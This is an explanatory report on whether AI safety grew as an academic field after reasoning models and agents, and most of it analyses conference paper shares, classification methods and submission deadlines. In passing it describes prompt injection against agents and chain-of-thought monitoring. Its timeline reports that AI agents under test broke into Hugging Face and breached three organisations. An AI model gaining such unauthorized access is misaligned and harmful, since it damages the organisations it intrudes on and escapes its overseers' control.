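# AI safety as an academic field, 2024–2026: did universities respond to reasoning models and agents?

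## What would count as an academic response to reasoning models and agents?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Researchers work on it in the companies that build these systems, in non-profit organisations and in universities, where professors and doctoral students publish papers, run workshops, open research centres and teach courses. Academic interest rose after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Early chatbots answered questions straight away. From late 2024, companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and during 2025 they released agents, which carry out whole tasks on a computer. It is hard to tell whether universities responded to these changes or their safety work simply kept growing as it had since ChatGPT, because academic work takes months or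 years to appear.

### What AI safety research covers

In its narrow sense, AI safety means research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems to guard against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Aligning a system means getting it to behave as people intend, and misalignment is a tendency to act against those intentions. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as a criminal using a model to write malware. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" to mean a scenario in which nobody can direct AI systems any longer and nobody has a clear way to regain control.

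The main areas of technical AI safety research are fairly settled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into assessing risks, building systems that meet a specification, monitoring systems in operation, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. It does not cover policy research.

Responsible AI covers safety as well as fairness, privacy, transparency and explainability. AI ethics is research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI safety, responsible AI and AI ethics overlap, and the number of papers counted depends heavily on which category is used.

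Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, show how much the wide sense can include. They object that recent discussion has narrowed AI safety to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and they reviewed the (mainly peer-reviewed) literature to see what researchers had published as safety work. Their search of two databases for terms such as "safe", "robust" and "align" next to terms for AI returned 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations and kept 383 after reading. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail when someone has mislabelled the training data. This is a real safety problem, but a researcher could study it without using a highly capable system, so a count based on these terms would barely change when a new kind of model arrived.

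The boundary also changes over time. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, but Bengio and colleagues dropped all four from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Definitions also differ between research centres. Simula (2026), a Norwegian research institute, divides its new centre's work into AI security, which deals with intentional harm, and AI safety, which deals with unintentional harm; the narrow sense above includes both. A comparison between years is only useful if it applies the same definition throughout.

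### How a subject becomes institutionalized

Institutionalization is the process by which a subject acquires lasting posts, centres, courses, publication venues and a regular literature. A topic can be popular without any of these. Once a subject has them, it can survive a drop in public interest, because people hold jobs in it and students enrol in it.

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) gives a sociological theory of when a group of scholars pushing for change is likely to emerge, gain prestige and reach some institutional stability. Frickel discussed the theory in an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). According to the theory, a movement does better when high-status researchers share its complaints, when it has access to money, jobs and places to meet possible recruits, and when its members present their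 ideas in terms that resonate with the rest of the field. In Frickel's view, the ideas that win are the ones whose champions organise support for them, and he rejected the common belief that the best new ideas drive science.

This offers a rival explanation for any growth in AI safety. A new grant programme or a well-run fellowship could produce more papers and posts in 2025 even without reasoning models. Frickel's example of new fields entering universities is the 1970s, when American universities created degree programmes in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies close together. He linked that period to a wave of political protest, but said he still lacked a systematic way to collect data on such clusters. He also warned that researchers can learn little about broad patterns from case studies, even detailed ones. Data on AI safety have a similar gap. There are two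 independent counts of conference papers but no comparable census of centres, hires and courses, so the evidence for those has to come from individual cases with known dates.

### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered that it was a sugar cube, then forced an explanation of each line to fit it. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra steps use computing power each time someone uses the model, and training costs more as well, but the model does much better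 on problems that it can break into parts. OpenAI (2024) reported that its reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13% for its earlier model GPT‑4o, though these were the company's own tests.

The chain of thought gives safety researchers something new to study. If it faithfully records how the model reached its answer, a person or a second program can read it and catch a harmful plan early. The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists keeping the chain of thought faithful and readable among its research priorities.

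An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a terminal (a window for typing commands). The model makes a plan, takes an action with one of its tools, reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating this loop with little or no human supervision. The software around the model that supplies the tools and memory is called scaffolding. An agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting a file, whereas a chatbot that gives bad advice leaves the user to act on it. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them.

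Reasoning models and agents are different, although many agents now run on reasoning models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1‑preview, was not an agent when it launched. It could not browse the web or accept files, and programmers could not connect it to their own tools.

The dates that matter are these:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1‑preview.
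- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases DeepSeek‑R1, a reasoning model whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download.
- During 2025: coding and computer-use agents come into wide use, among them Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a sharp rise in the deployment of agents that year.
- July 2026: agents that OpenAI was testing break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI set out in a technical report the following month. On 30 July Anthropic discloses that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

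### Why academic output trails events

The response lag is the time between an event and the first academic output that could reflect it. Limited access to models causes part of the lag. When o1‑preview came out, OpenAI limited paying ChatGPT users to 30 messages a week (raised to 50 five days later) and opened the API only to developers in usage tier 5, at 20 requests a minute. Many academic experiments need thousands of answers from a model, so a small research group could do little at first. DeepSeek‑R1 removed much of that obstacle, since a group with enough hardware could run the model on its own.

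A preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, can appear within weeks of a model's release. Bengio and colleagues cite a November 2024 preprint on surpassing o1‑preview by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It appeared less than three months after o1‑preview's release. The preprint is about capabilities, but a safety paper could appear as quickly.

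Peer review adds to the delay. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where papers for the fully reviewed main track are due roughly half a year before the meeting. Journals and large literature reviews can take longer. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is dated 2025, but their search ended on 1 November 2023, so a reader could easily mistake its description of the field before reasoning models for a current one.

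Workshops are smaller, more lightly reviewed meetings attached to a conference, and organisers usually have to apply to hold them each year. A yearly schedule can delay even a community that moves quickly. The *Singapore Consensus* came from a meeting of scientists in April 2025. They next met in May 2026, and only the report of that later meeting had a companion volume on the risks of agents.

Teaching and hiring depend on university calendars and budgets. A professor can add a week on agents to an existing seminar almost at will, but a new permanent course needs approval. A faculty post needs money, an advertisement and interviews, and the person hired often starts in the next academic year. A centre needs a funder and usually partners; Simula established its centre in February 2026 after nearly two years of preparation.

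| Output | Estimated lag | Earliest date for a trace of o1‑preview |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Weeks to three months | Autumn 2024 |
| Conference paper | Eight months or more | Summer 2025 |
| Workshop | Six to eighteen months | Spring 2025 |
| Course | One term for a seminar, a year or more for a permanent course | Early 2025 |
| Faculty hire | One to two years | Autumn 2025 |
| New centre | About two years | Autumn 2026 |

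The figures for preprints and centres each come from a single case with a known date. The other figures are estimates based on the academic calendar, and some cases will fall outside them.

Change across a whole university system takes much longer. *Institutional Context and Growth of New Research Fields* (Jappe and Heinze, 2016) traced how 82 German and 155 American state universities took up two discoveries that later won Nobel Prizes: the scanning tunnelling microscope of 1982 and buckminsterfullerenes, a new form of carbon molecule found in 1985. It classed a university as an early adopter if its scientists published at least five follow-up papers in the first five years. Six universities met that standard for the microscope (four American and two German), and six met it for the carbon molecules (all American).

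The comparison is limited because physics in the 1980s had no public preprint servers, the work needed specialised laboratory equipment, and five-year periods cannot show changes that happen within two years. But the mechanism Jappe and Heinze propose still applies well. They treat the professor as the smallest unit that can decide to enter a new field. Either an existing professor changes subject or the university recruits someone who already works in the new one. Where budgets and posts are growing, a university can add the new field to the old ones, which they call layering. Where budgets are flat, the new field can grow only if another shrinks. They call this displacement, and established professors tend to resist it.

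### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that reasoning models and agents drew additional people, money and attention into academic AI safety, so that growth sped up after late 2024. The other is that the rise set off by ChatGPT continued at a steadier rate and would have looked much the same without the newer systems.

An increase in safety papers from 2024 to 2025 would fit either steady continuation or a new spurt, and the difference is whether growth sped up. Since AI conferences as a whole are growing, the useful measure is the safety share, meaning safety papers as a percentage of all papers accepted at a set of conferences in a year. If the share went 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% over four years, it would gain one percentage point each year, which is steady continuation, even though its yearly growth rate would fall from 50% to 33% and then 25%. In a new spurt, the share might go 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, with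 each gain larger than the last. Growth rates alone could make the steady series look like a slowdown, so it matters whether a claim is based on growth rates or percentage-point gains.

If there was a new spurt, the safety share of papers should show larger yearly gains from mid-2025 onwards, and preprints should jump earlier. If earlier growth simply continued, the gains should be about the same size as those of 2023 and 2024, or smaller. Topics could shift in either case. A professor who stops testing chatbots and starts testing agents has responded to the new systems without adding to the total number of papers, so a rise in papers about agents would not by itself show which happened. Some of the interest in agents is also older than the products. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2023 conference paper on harms from increasingly agentic algorithmic systems.

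If there was a new spurt, more new workshops and conferences should have started each year than before, many of them devoted to agents or to reading chains of thought. If the earlier trend continued, existing workshops should have returned and taken on the new topics, with new ones added at roughly the earlier pace.

New centres are a poor test, at least for now. If planning takes about two years, a centre that opened in 2025 was planned in the aftermath of ChatGPT, even if its website now mentions agents. We would therefore expect a good number of openings between 2024 and 2026 whether earlier growth continued or a new spurt began, because centres from a new spurt would mostly open from late 2026. Founding documents and grant dates are better evidence of cause than opening dates.

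Posts that universities first advertised in the 2025–26 academic year could reflect o1‑preview and perhaps the first agents. If there was a new spurt of growth, we would expect noticeably more AI safety posts than in the two years before, with agent security or the oversight of reasoning models in the job descriptions. If earlier growth simply continued, the number of posts would climb gradually and the descriptions would stay general. Courses can change faster than hiring. In a new spurt, universities would start courses built around agents from 2025, whereas under continued growth, established AI safety courses would spread to more universities and gain a few lectures.

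## What share of AI conference papers is about safety?

About 6% of the papers that the leading AI conferences accepted in 2025 were about safety in the narrow sense, up from 1.5% in 2023. At the two big conferences that had already met by autumn 2026, the share was 8.3%. These figures come from two counts in which a language model read the title and abstract of every accepted paper and decided whether safety was its main subject. Researchers who search for keywords instead, or who define safety more broadly, find much less growth. In one keyword count, safety's share did not rise between 2024 and 2025.

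### Three conferences, 2019 to 2026

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most prominent work at three yearly conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A public tracker released in 2026 covers the papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and those that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025, which makes 55,794 in all. The tracker's builders gave the title and abstract of each paper to the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash and had it choose one of four classes:

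- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety. It put each paper in only one class, so a paper about whether a safety filter treats dialects fairly counts as either safety or ethics.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | Accepted papers |
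|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. They accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, but would have accepted about 41 if safety had kept its 2019 share.

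The builders describe the rise from 0.3% to 8.3% as roughly 25-fold. That is correct, but it depends heavily on the nine safety papers counted in 2019. If the model missed five others that year, the true rise would be about 16-fold. The figures from 2024 onwards are much more reliable, because a few mistakes barely change a count of several hundred.

The 2026 row has no NeurIPS papers because the conference does not meet until December and the tracker's builders have not classified its papers. NeurIPS (2026) announced workshops for 11 to 13 December in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. According to the listing site MyHuiban, authors were due to hear decisions on 24 September, so a list of accepted papers may well come out before the meeting.

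The missing papers would probably not change the 8.3% by much, because the builders found similar safety shares at all three conferences. The main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If NeurIPS accepts that many papers again, the share for all of 2026 would be 7.6% if 6% of them are about safety and 8.8% if 10% are. The 2026 share would fall to the 2025 level only if fewer than 1% of NeurIPS papers were about safety.

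The tracker also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work. Its builders therefore present it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the whole safety field. They wanted to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that people sometimes disagreed. They have published the classification prompt, the data and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so anyone can check a doubtful case. But they report no test of how often a second model or a human reader would agree with the labels.

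### Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025

*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), does report such tests. It covers 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences. Four general machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI) supply 76.5% of the papers, three conferences on language processing supply 21.1%, and three on ethics and society supply 2.5%. The count excludes workshops and separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Excluding those tracks probably leaves out some safety papers, because researchers tend to send new tests for harmful behaviour to benchmark tracks.

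Silva and Oduro measured the growth of AI safety research as part of a study of whether it deals with harm to Black people. They concluded that it does not. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, eight mentioned race and none named a Black community. They chose the narrow definition because AI companies use it to decide which risks they must act on. Their criticism is stronger if safety is a large and growing part of AI research, so their checks on the classification deserve a close look.

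| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5% | 34 | 6,946 |
| 2021 and 2022 | 0.7% | 126 | 16,935 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 160 | 10,736 |
| 2024 | 4.0% | 580 | 14,513 |
| 2025 | 6.4% | 1,282 | 20,160 |

The figure of 126 papers for 2021 and 2022 comes from subtracting the other years from the total. Silva and Oduro excluded the 2026 papers they had collected because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

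Their classification has two stages. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reads the title and abstract and assigns one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. The prompt tells the model to choose ethics or safety when unsure, because a later step can remove papers that don't belong, but nobody rechecks the papers the model drops. This stage kept 8,374 papers, with 5,202 classified as ethics and 3,172 as safety.

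In the second stage, another version of the same model reads each of those papers again, using a much longer prompt with worked examples of difficult cases. It scores how central the concern is to the paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for one of several equally important goals and 3 for the main goal. Dropping the papers that scored 1 removed almost a third of the safety papers and about a fifth of the ethics papers. The model records any disagreement with the class a paper was given in the first stage but cannot change that class.

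The prompts also include rules for subjects that more than one field claims:

- Social bias in language models counts as ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models.
- Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even when the model is a toy. Explanations meant for the people whom a decision affects count as ethics.
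- Methods for training models without exposing personal data count as ethics, while attacks that extract training data from a large language model count as safety.
- Adversarial robustness, which means resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, counts as reliability for narrow image classifiers and as safety for large language models and agents.

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples of 400 and 454 papers with Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model from a different family. They then adjusted the results so that the samples represented the whole collection. Simple agreement between two models can mislead. If both models said "not safety" to nearly everything, they would agree most of the time without any skill. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

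κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the two models agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each model uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Decision | Agreement | Kappa | Human reader sided with the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as ethics or safety, or drop | 98% | 0.89 | 12 of 30 disagreements |
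| Which of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 | not tested |
| Is the concern central enough to confirm? | 85% | 0.46 | 29 of 34 disagreements |

The models agree well on the class of a paper and much less well on whether safety is central to it. On the second question they agree on 85% of papers, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.46. Silva and Oduro point out that kappa drops sharply when one label dominates, and here 77% of the papers pass the test. Gwet's AC1, which is steadier in such cases, is 0.79. Silva and Oduro still call centrality their weakest label and warn that the confirmed counts are less certain than their other results.

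One of the two authors then read the title and abstract of every paper on which the models disagreed about a label that mattered for the findings, including the labels about race. The author agreed with the main model on 96 of these 131 labels (73%), which covered 124 papers. At the first stage the main model did worse than Gemma, but all 18 of its mistakes were papers it should have dropped, and that stage was designed to let in too many. At the second stage the main model was usually right, so that stage mostly removes the right papers.

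This check covered only papers on which the two models disagreed, so it missed any that both misjudged in the same way. One person did the labelling, so it is unknown how often two people would agree. Silva and Oduro promise to release their code and data once the paper is accepted.

### How far the two counts confirm each other

The two counts give similar safety shares: 1.5% in both for 2023, 4.2% and 4.0% for 2024, and 6.1% and 6.4% for 2025. However, the counts are not fully independent.

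The two counts largely cover the same papers. The tracker's three conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's collection. Silva and Oduro's combined total of accepted papers at these conferences matches the tracker's exactly for 2020, 2022 and 2023 and is one paper lower for 2024. The totals differ by 70 papers in 2025 and by 298 in 2021. The close totals in most years are reassuring about the denominators, as is Silva and Oduro's figure for NeurIPS 2025, which is only four papers below the official one. But the overlap also means that the two counts are largely based on reading the same abstracts.

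Both counts also used DeepSeek models to classify papers by title and abstract, and their four classes have almost the same names. If DeepSeek's models tend to label papers as safety where a human expert would not, that would affect both counts. The best evidence against this is the test with Gemma, whose labels would have led the first stage to keep 12.5% of the papers as ethics or safety instead of 12.1%. But Gemma used the same prompts, so the test gives little evidence about whether a different wording would have produced a different curve.

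The match also depends on the second stage. Silva and Oduro report that the share of safety papers before that stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher every year, which would put 2025 at around 8%. The tracker has no such stage but still gives 6.1%, perhaps because its builders did not tell the model to lean towards counting a paper as safety when in doubt. The safety share in 2025 was probably between 6% and 8%, and either figure is several times higher than the 2023 share.

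### Safety overtakes ethics

In Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025. Across all ten conferences, they counted 1,282 safety papers (6.4%) and 1,213 ethics papers (6.0%). That gap of 69 papers is too small to support a strong conclusion, because the test for centrality is not very reliable. The gap was much wider at the seven machine-learning and language-processing conferences, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

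The difference comes from where the two groups publish. About a third of ethics papers in the six years appeared at the three conferences on ethics and society, including the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Only 63 safety papers appeared there, and 97.1% of safety papers appeared at the seven general conferences. Someone who attends only NeurIPS or ICML will therefore get an exaggerated impression that safety has displaced ethics.

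The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, while their share of all accepted papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. The number of safety papers grew much faster than the conferences did.

The result also depends on whether privacy counts as ethics. Silva and Oduro include it, and it makes up 949 of their 4,226 ethics papers. Counting privacy as a separate subject gives safety a clearer lead in 2025.

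### How the definition changes the curve

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which follows trends in AI research, wrote its own definition of AI safety research because it found no widely accepted standard for what to include. Every organisation that counts safety papers faces the same problem, and their choices about what to include greatly affect the count.

The best-known count of this kind is in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The count covers responsible AI as a whole, not only safety. The institute's staff selected papers containing certain keywords at six conferences: ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, AAAI, FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They found 992 papers in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8%. Over the same year, the tracker's count of safety papers more than tripled.

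Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 1,521 responsible AI papers in 2025, a further rise of 19%. Among these, papers on security and safety rose from 276 in 2023 to 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025. By 2025 they were the largest of the report's four subjects, ahead of fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405), and privacy and data governance (248). Silva and Oduro's ethics category combines fairness with privacy. Together these could total as many as 710 papers, or fewer because Stanford HAI can count one paper under several subjects, so safety had not clearly overtaken ethics under these categories.

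Stanford HAI gives the share of responsible AI papers at each of the six conferences but not the combined share. Dividing its counts by the number of papers Silva and Oduro collected from the same conferences gives an approximate combined share, which the table shows beside the two narrow counts.

| Count | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, narrow definition, three conferences | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
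| Safety, narrow definition, ten conferences | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Security and safety, by keyword, six conferences | 3.1% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| All responsible AI, by keyword, six conferences | 9.0% | 11.6% | 10.9% | 9.5% |

In the keyword count, security and safety papers already made up 3.1% of the total in 2020, when the narrow counts found almost none. Their share fell slightly in 2025, while the narrow counts rose by about two percentage points. The number of responsible AI papers as a whole grew every year, but their share fell after 2023 because the conferences grew faster.

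Part of the gap comes from how the two methods classify papers. Stanford HAI has a separate category for transparency and explainability, which probably includes many interpretability papers. In the narrow counts, interpretability is the largest topic within safety. Vocabulary may also contribute. Words such as "secure" and "safe" were common in machine learning long before ChatGPT, which would explain the high starting point, and a keyword list can miss papers that use newer terms.

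The keyword count also varies sharply from year to year. In the 2025 edition, the share of responsible AI papers at NeurIPS fell by almost five percentage points between 2023 and 2024, to 9.0%, while the share at ICML more than doubled, to 8.2%. At AAAI, the share dropped from about 13% to 8% in 2025. The research at a conference rarely changes so quickly, so some of this movement probably comes from the method. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 edition's statement that the share at the general conferences has remained flat since 2019.

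In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) show how keyword searches can overcount safety papers. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences to measure how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They tested 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The safety terms caught 90.7% of the safety papers, but the false-positive rate was 41.3%. This is not surprising, since the list included "testing" and "validation", which can appear in almost any machine-learning paper. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each matching paper was mainly about safety or ethics. It rejected 46% of the matches, leaving 6,442 papers.

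Two people checked a sample of 120 of the filter's decisions, and their agreement with the model was 0.91 and 0.94. But the filter's prompt defined AI safety broadly, as the technical challenge of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended, and listed robustness and interpretability among the examples.

Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers with their own collection. The two classifications mostly agreed about ethics: 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics were ethics in the later study too. They disagreed about safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, the first stage of the later classification put:

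- 27.3% in safety
- 31.0% in reliability and explainability
- 32.1% in general machine learning
- 9.6% in ethics

The 31.0% in reliability mostly reflect a difference in scope. A paper on making an image classifier cope with blurred photographs is safety research under the broad definition and reliability research under the narrow one. The 32.1% in general machine learning are harder to defend as safety under either definition. Silva and Oduro explain that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, giving conservative reinforcement learning as an example. The 27.3% figure comes from the lenient first stage, before the test of whether safety is central to the paper, so the final overlap would be even smaller.

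The conferences' own labels do not settle what share of papers is about safety. In the Hugging Face list of papers accepted at ICML 2026, the safety subject area includes a paper on making language models hallucinate (state falsehoods with confidence) and another on detecting images made by AI. At least the hallucination paper would fit better in the separate class that the narrow counts have for truthfulness and reliability. A paper on aligning models with conflicting human preferences has "AI Safety" among its keywords but is listed under large language models. Counting the papers in ICML's safety area would miss some alignment research and include work on other problems.

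Another weakness of literature database searches is that they don't count AI papers on other subjects. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) examined AI safety publications from 1995 to June 2025 in Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and found that 81.58% of them came from the last five years. Research on AI in general also grew quickly in those years, so this figure cannot show whether safety's share of the field grew. The two conference counts can show this because a model classified every accepted paper, including the great majority that have nothing to do with safety.

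The choice of definition matters most when growth is expressed as a multiple. After the second of Silva and Oduro's two stages, the safety share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, a thirteenfold increase. Before the second stage, the share was about 1.5 to 2 points higher in each year, so it must have risen from about 2% to about 8%, a fourfold increase. The gain is about six percentage points in both cases, but the multiple is larger after the second stage because a strict test removes most of the few early papers.

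Even when measured in percentage points, the change in safety's share of papers can depend on how safety is defined, as the keyword count shows. Broad definitions include a large body of research on robustness and explainability that predates ChatGPT. If that research grows no faster than the conferences, it can hide a rise in the narrower subject. The finding that safety makes up a growing share of AI research therefore holds for the narrow definition and should not be extended to responsible AI as a whole.

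The narrow definition is biased in the opposite direction. Its rule on adversarial robustness classifies a professor's 2021 work on attacks against image classifiers as reliability, but the same professor's 2025 work on attacks against language models as safety, although the research question has barely changed. Some of the measured rise must come from researchers who kept their subject but changed the system they study. Neither count separates them from people who are new to safety.

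## Did safety's share rise faster once reasoning models appeared?

Safety's share of conference papers rose about as fast after reasoning models appeared as it had just before. It gained between 1.9 and 2.6 percentage points a year from 2023 to 2026. Reasoning models cannot have caused the largest gain, from 1.5% in 2023 to about 4% in 2024, because researchers had submitted the 2024 papers before OpenAI released o1‑preview on 12 September 2024. Yearly figures cannot show how the share would have changed without the new systems, and neither count covers papers written after the agent break-ins of mid-2026.

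### When the papers were due

The year in a conference's name is a poor guide to when its authors did the work. NeurIPS meets in December but closes to submissions in May, and ICLR takes papers in the autumn for a meeting the following spring. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* for 2024 set a deadline of 22 May, sixteen weeks before o1‑preview was released, and ICML's 2024 deadline was 1 February. ICLR's deadlines for the three meetings after 2024 fell between 24 September and 1 October, so its 2024 deadline was probably around the end of September 2023.

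The later deadlines also come from the conferences' own announcements. For the 2025 meetings, the deadlines were 1 October 2024 for ICLR (*Call for Papers*), 30 January 2025 for ICML and 15 May 2025 for NeurIPS (*Call For Papers 2025*). For the 2026 meetings, they were 24 September 2025 for ICLR (*Call for Papers*), 28 January 2026 for ICML and 6 May 2026 for NeurIPS. The ICML 2026 deadline is the last one in the tracker's data.

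| Conference | Full papers due | Distance from o1‑preview | Room to respond to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | About the end of September 2023 (estimate) | A year before | None |
| ICML 2024 | 1 February 2024 | 7 months before | None |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 22 May 2024 | Nearly 4 months before | None |
| ICLR 2025 | 1 October 2024 | 19 days after | Almost none |
| ICML 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 4½ months after | Some |
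| NeurIPS 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 8 months after | Good |
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 12 months after | Full |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 16½ months after | Full |
| NeurIPS 2026 (not yet counted) | 6 May 2026 | Nearly 20 months after | Full |

All three deadlines behind the 2024 figure fell before the release of o1‑preview. NeurIPS announced its 2024 decisions on 25 September and took final versions until 30 October, so some authors may have added a remark about the new model. But nobody could have turned a paper on another subject into a safety paper at that stage.

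The 2025 papers come from three conferences with different deadlines. Of the papers that Silva and Oduro collected for that year, 30% came from ICLR, 27% from ICML and 43% from NeurIPS. ICLR's abstracts were due 15 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and full papers were due after 19. During that time, OpenAI limited most users to a few dozen messages a week with the model. Authors could revise their ICLR papers during the discussion with reviewers in November, but reviewers were allowed to ignore changes that went well beyond the original submission.

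Conference rules also give authors time to catch up. For its 2025 meeting, ICLR did not require authors to compare their work with peer-reviewed papers published on or after 1 July 2024, three months before the deadline. NeurIPS made a similar allowance in 2025 for work that went online after 1 March. These rules cover papers, not models, but if reviewers cannot require a comparison with a three-month-old paper, they are unlikely to require authors to use a model released three weeks earlier.

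The 2026 conference year is the first in which every author had at least a year to react to reasoning models, and the first in which many could have reacted to the coding and computer-use agents of 2025. These dates are firm only for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which account for 61% of the 2024 papers in Silva and Oduro's dataset. The other seven conferences in the dataset have their own schedules.

### Multiples and percentage points

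Growth in a share can be stated as a multiple or as a gain in percentage points. For the tracker's figures for 2024 and 2025, the steps are:

- 2024: 370 ÷ 8,905 = 4.16%
- 2025: 744 ÷ 12,249 = 6.07%
- Multiple: 6.07 ÷ 4.16 = 1.5
- Gain: 6.07 − 4.16 = 1.9 percentage points

The same calculation for the other years gives this table, which uses unrounded shares throughout.

| Period | Tracker, multiple | Tracker, points gained | Silva and Oduro, multiple | Silva and Oduro, points gained |
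|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 1.6 | 0.6 | – | – |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 1.4 | 2.3 | – | – |

The multiples make it look as if growth collapsed after 2024. The gains look like a steady climb. Both describe the same papers, and one formula connects them:

multiple = 1 + gain ÷ last year's share

From 2023 to 2026 the tracker's share rose by 6.8 points, an average of 2.27 a year. If it had risen by that same amount each year, the yearly multiples would have been 2.5, 1.6 and 1.4, close to the 2.7, 1.5 and 1.4 in the table. The 2025 share would also have been within a hundredth of a point of the actual one. So the falling multiples are not evidence that interest in safety was fading.

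The gains in share are a better guide here than the multiples. A steady multiple of 2.7 would have taken the share to 11% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. That growth could not have lasted, so we can learn very little from the fall in the multiple. Multiples also depend more heavily on the definition of safety. On Silva and Oduro's figures from before their second stage, they would be about 1.8 and 1.4 instead of 2.7 and 1.6.

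On either reading, no later increase is as large as the one from 2023 to 2024. The Stanford keyword count also has its rise in that year, although it differs from the other two in most respects.

The gain in safety's share grew from 1.9 to 2.3 points between the last two periods, but an increase this small could be chance. If we treat each year's accepted papers as a random draw from everything the field might have produced, the standard error of a share p among n papers is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.25 points for 2026. With the errors for three years combined, the gain would have had to grow by about one point to stand out from chance, and it grew by 0.35. In 2024 the gain grew by 2.1 points, well above the 0.8 or so needed that year. The test covers only sampling error and assumes the model's labels are correct.

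### The calendar and the missing conference

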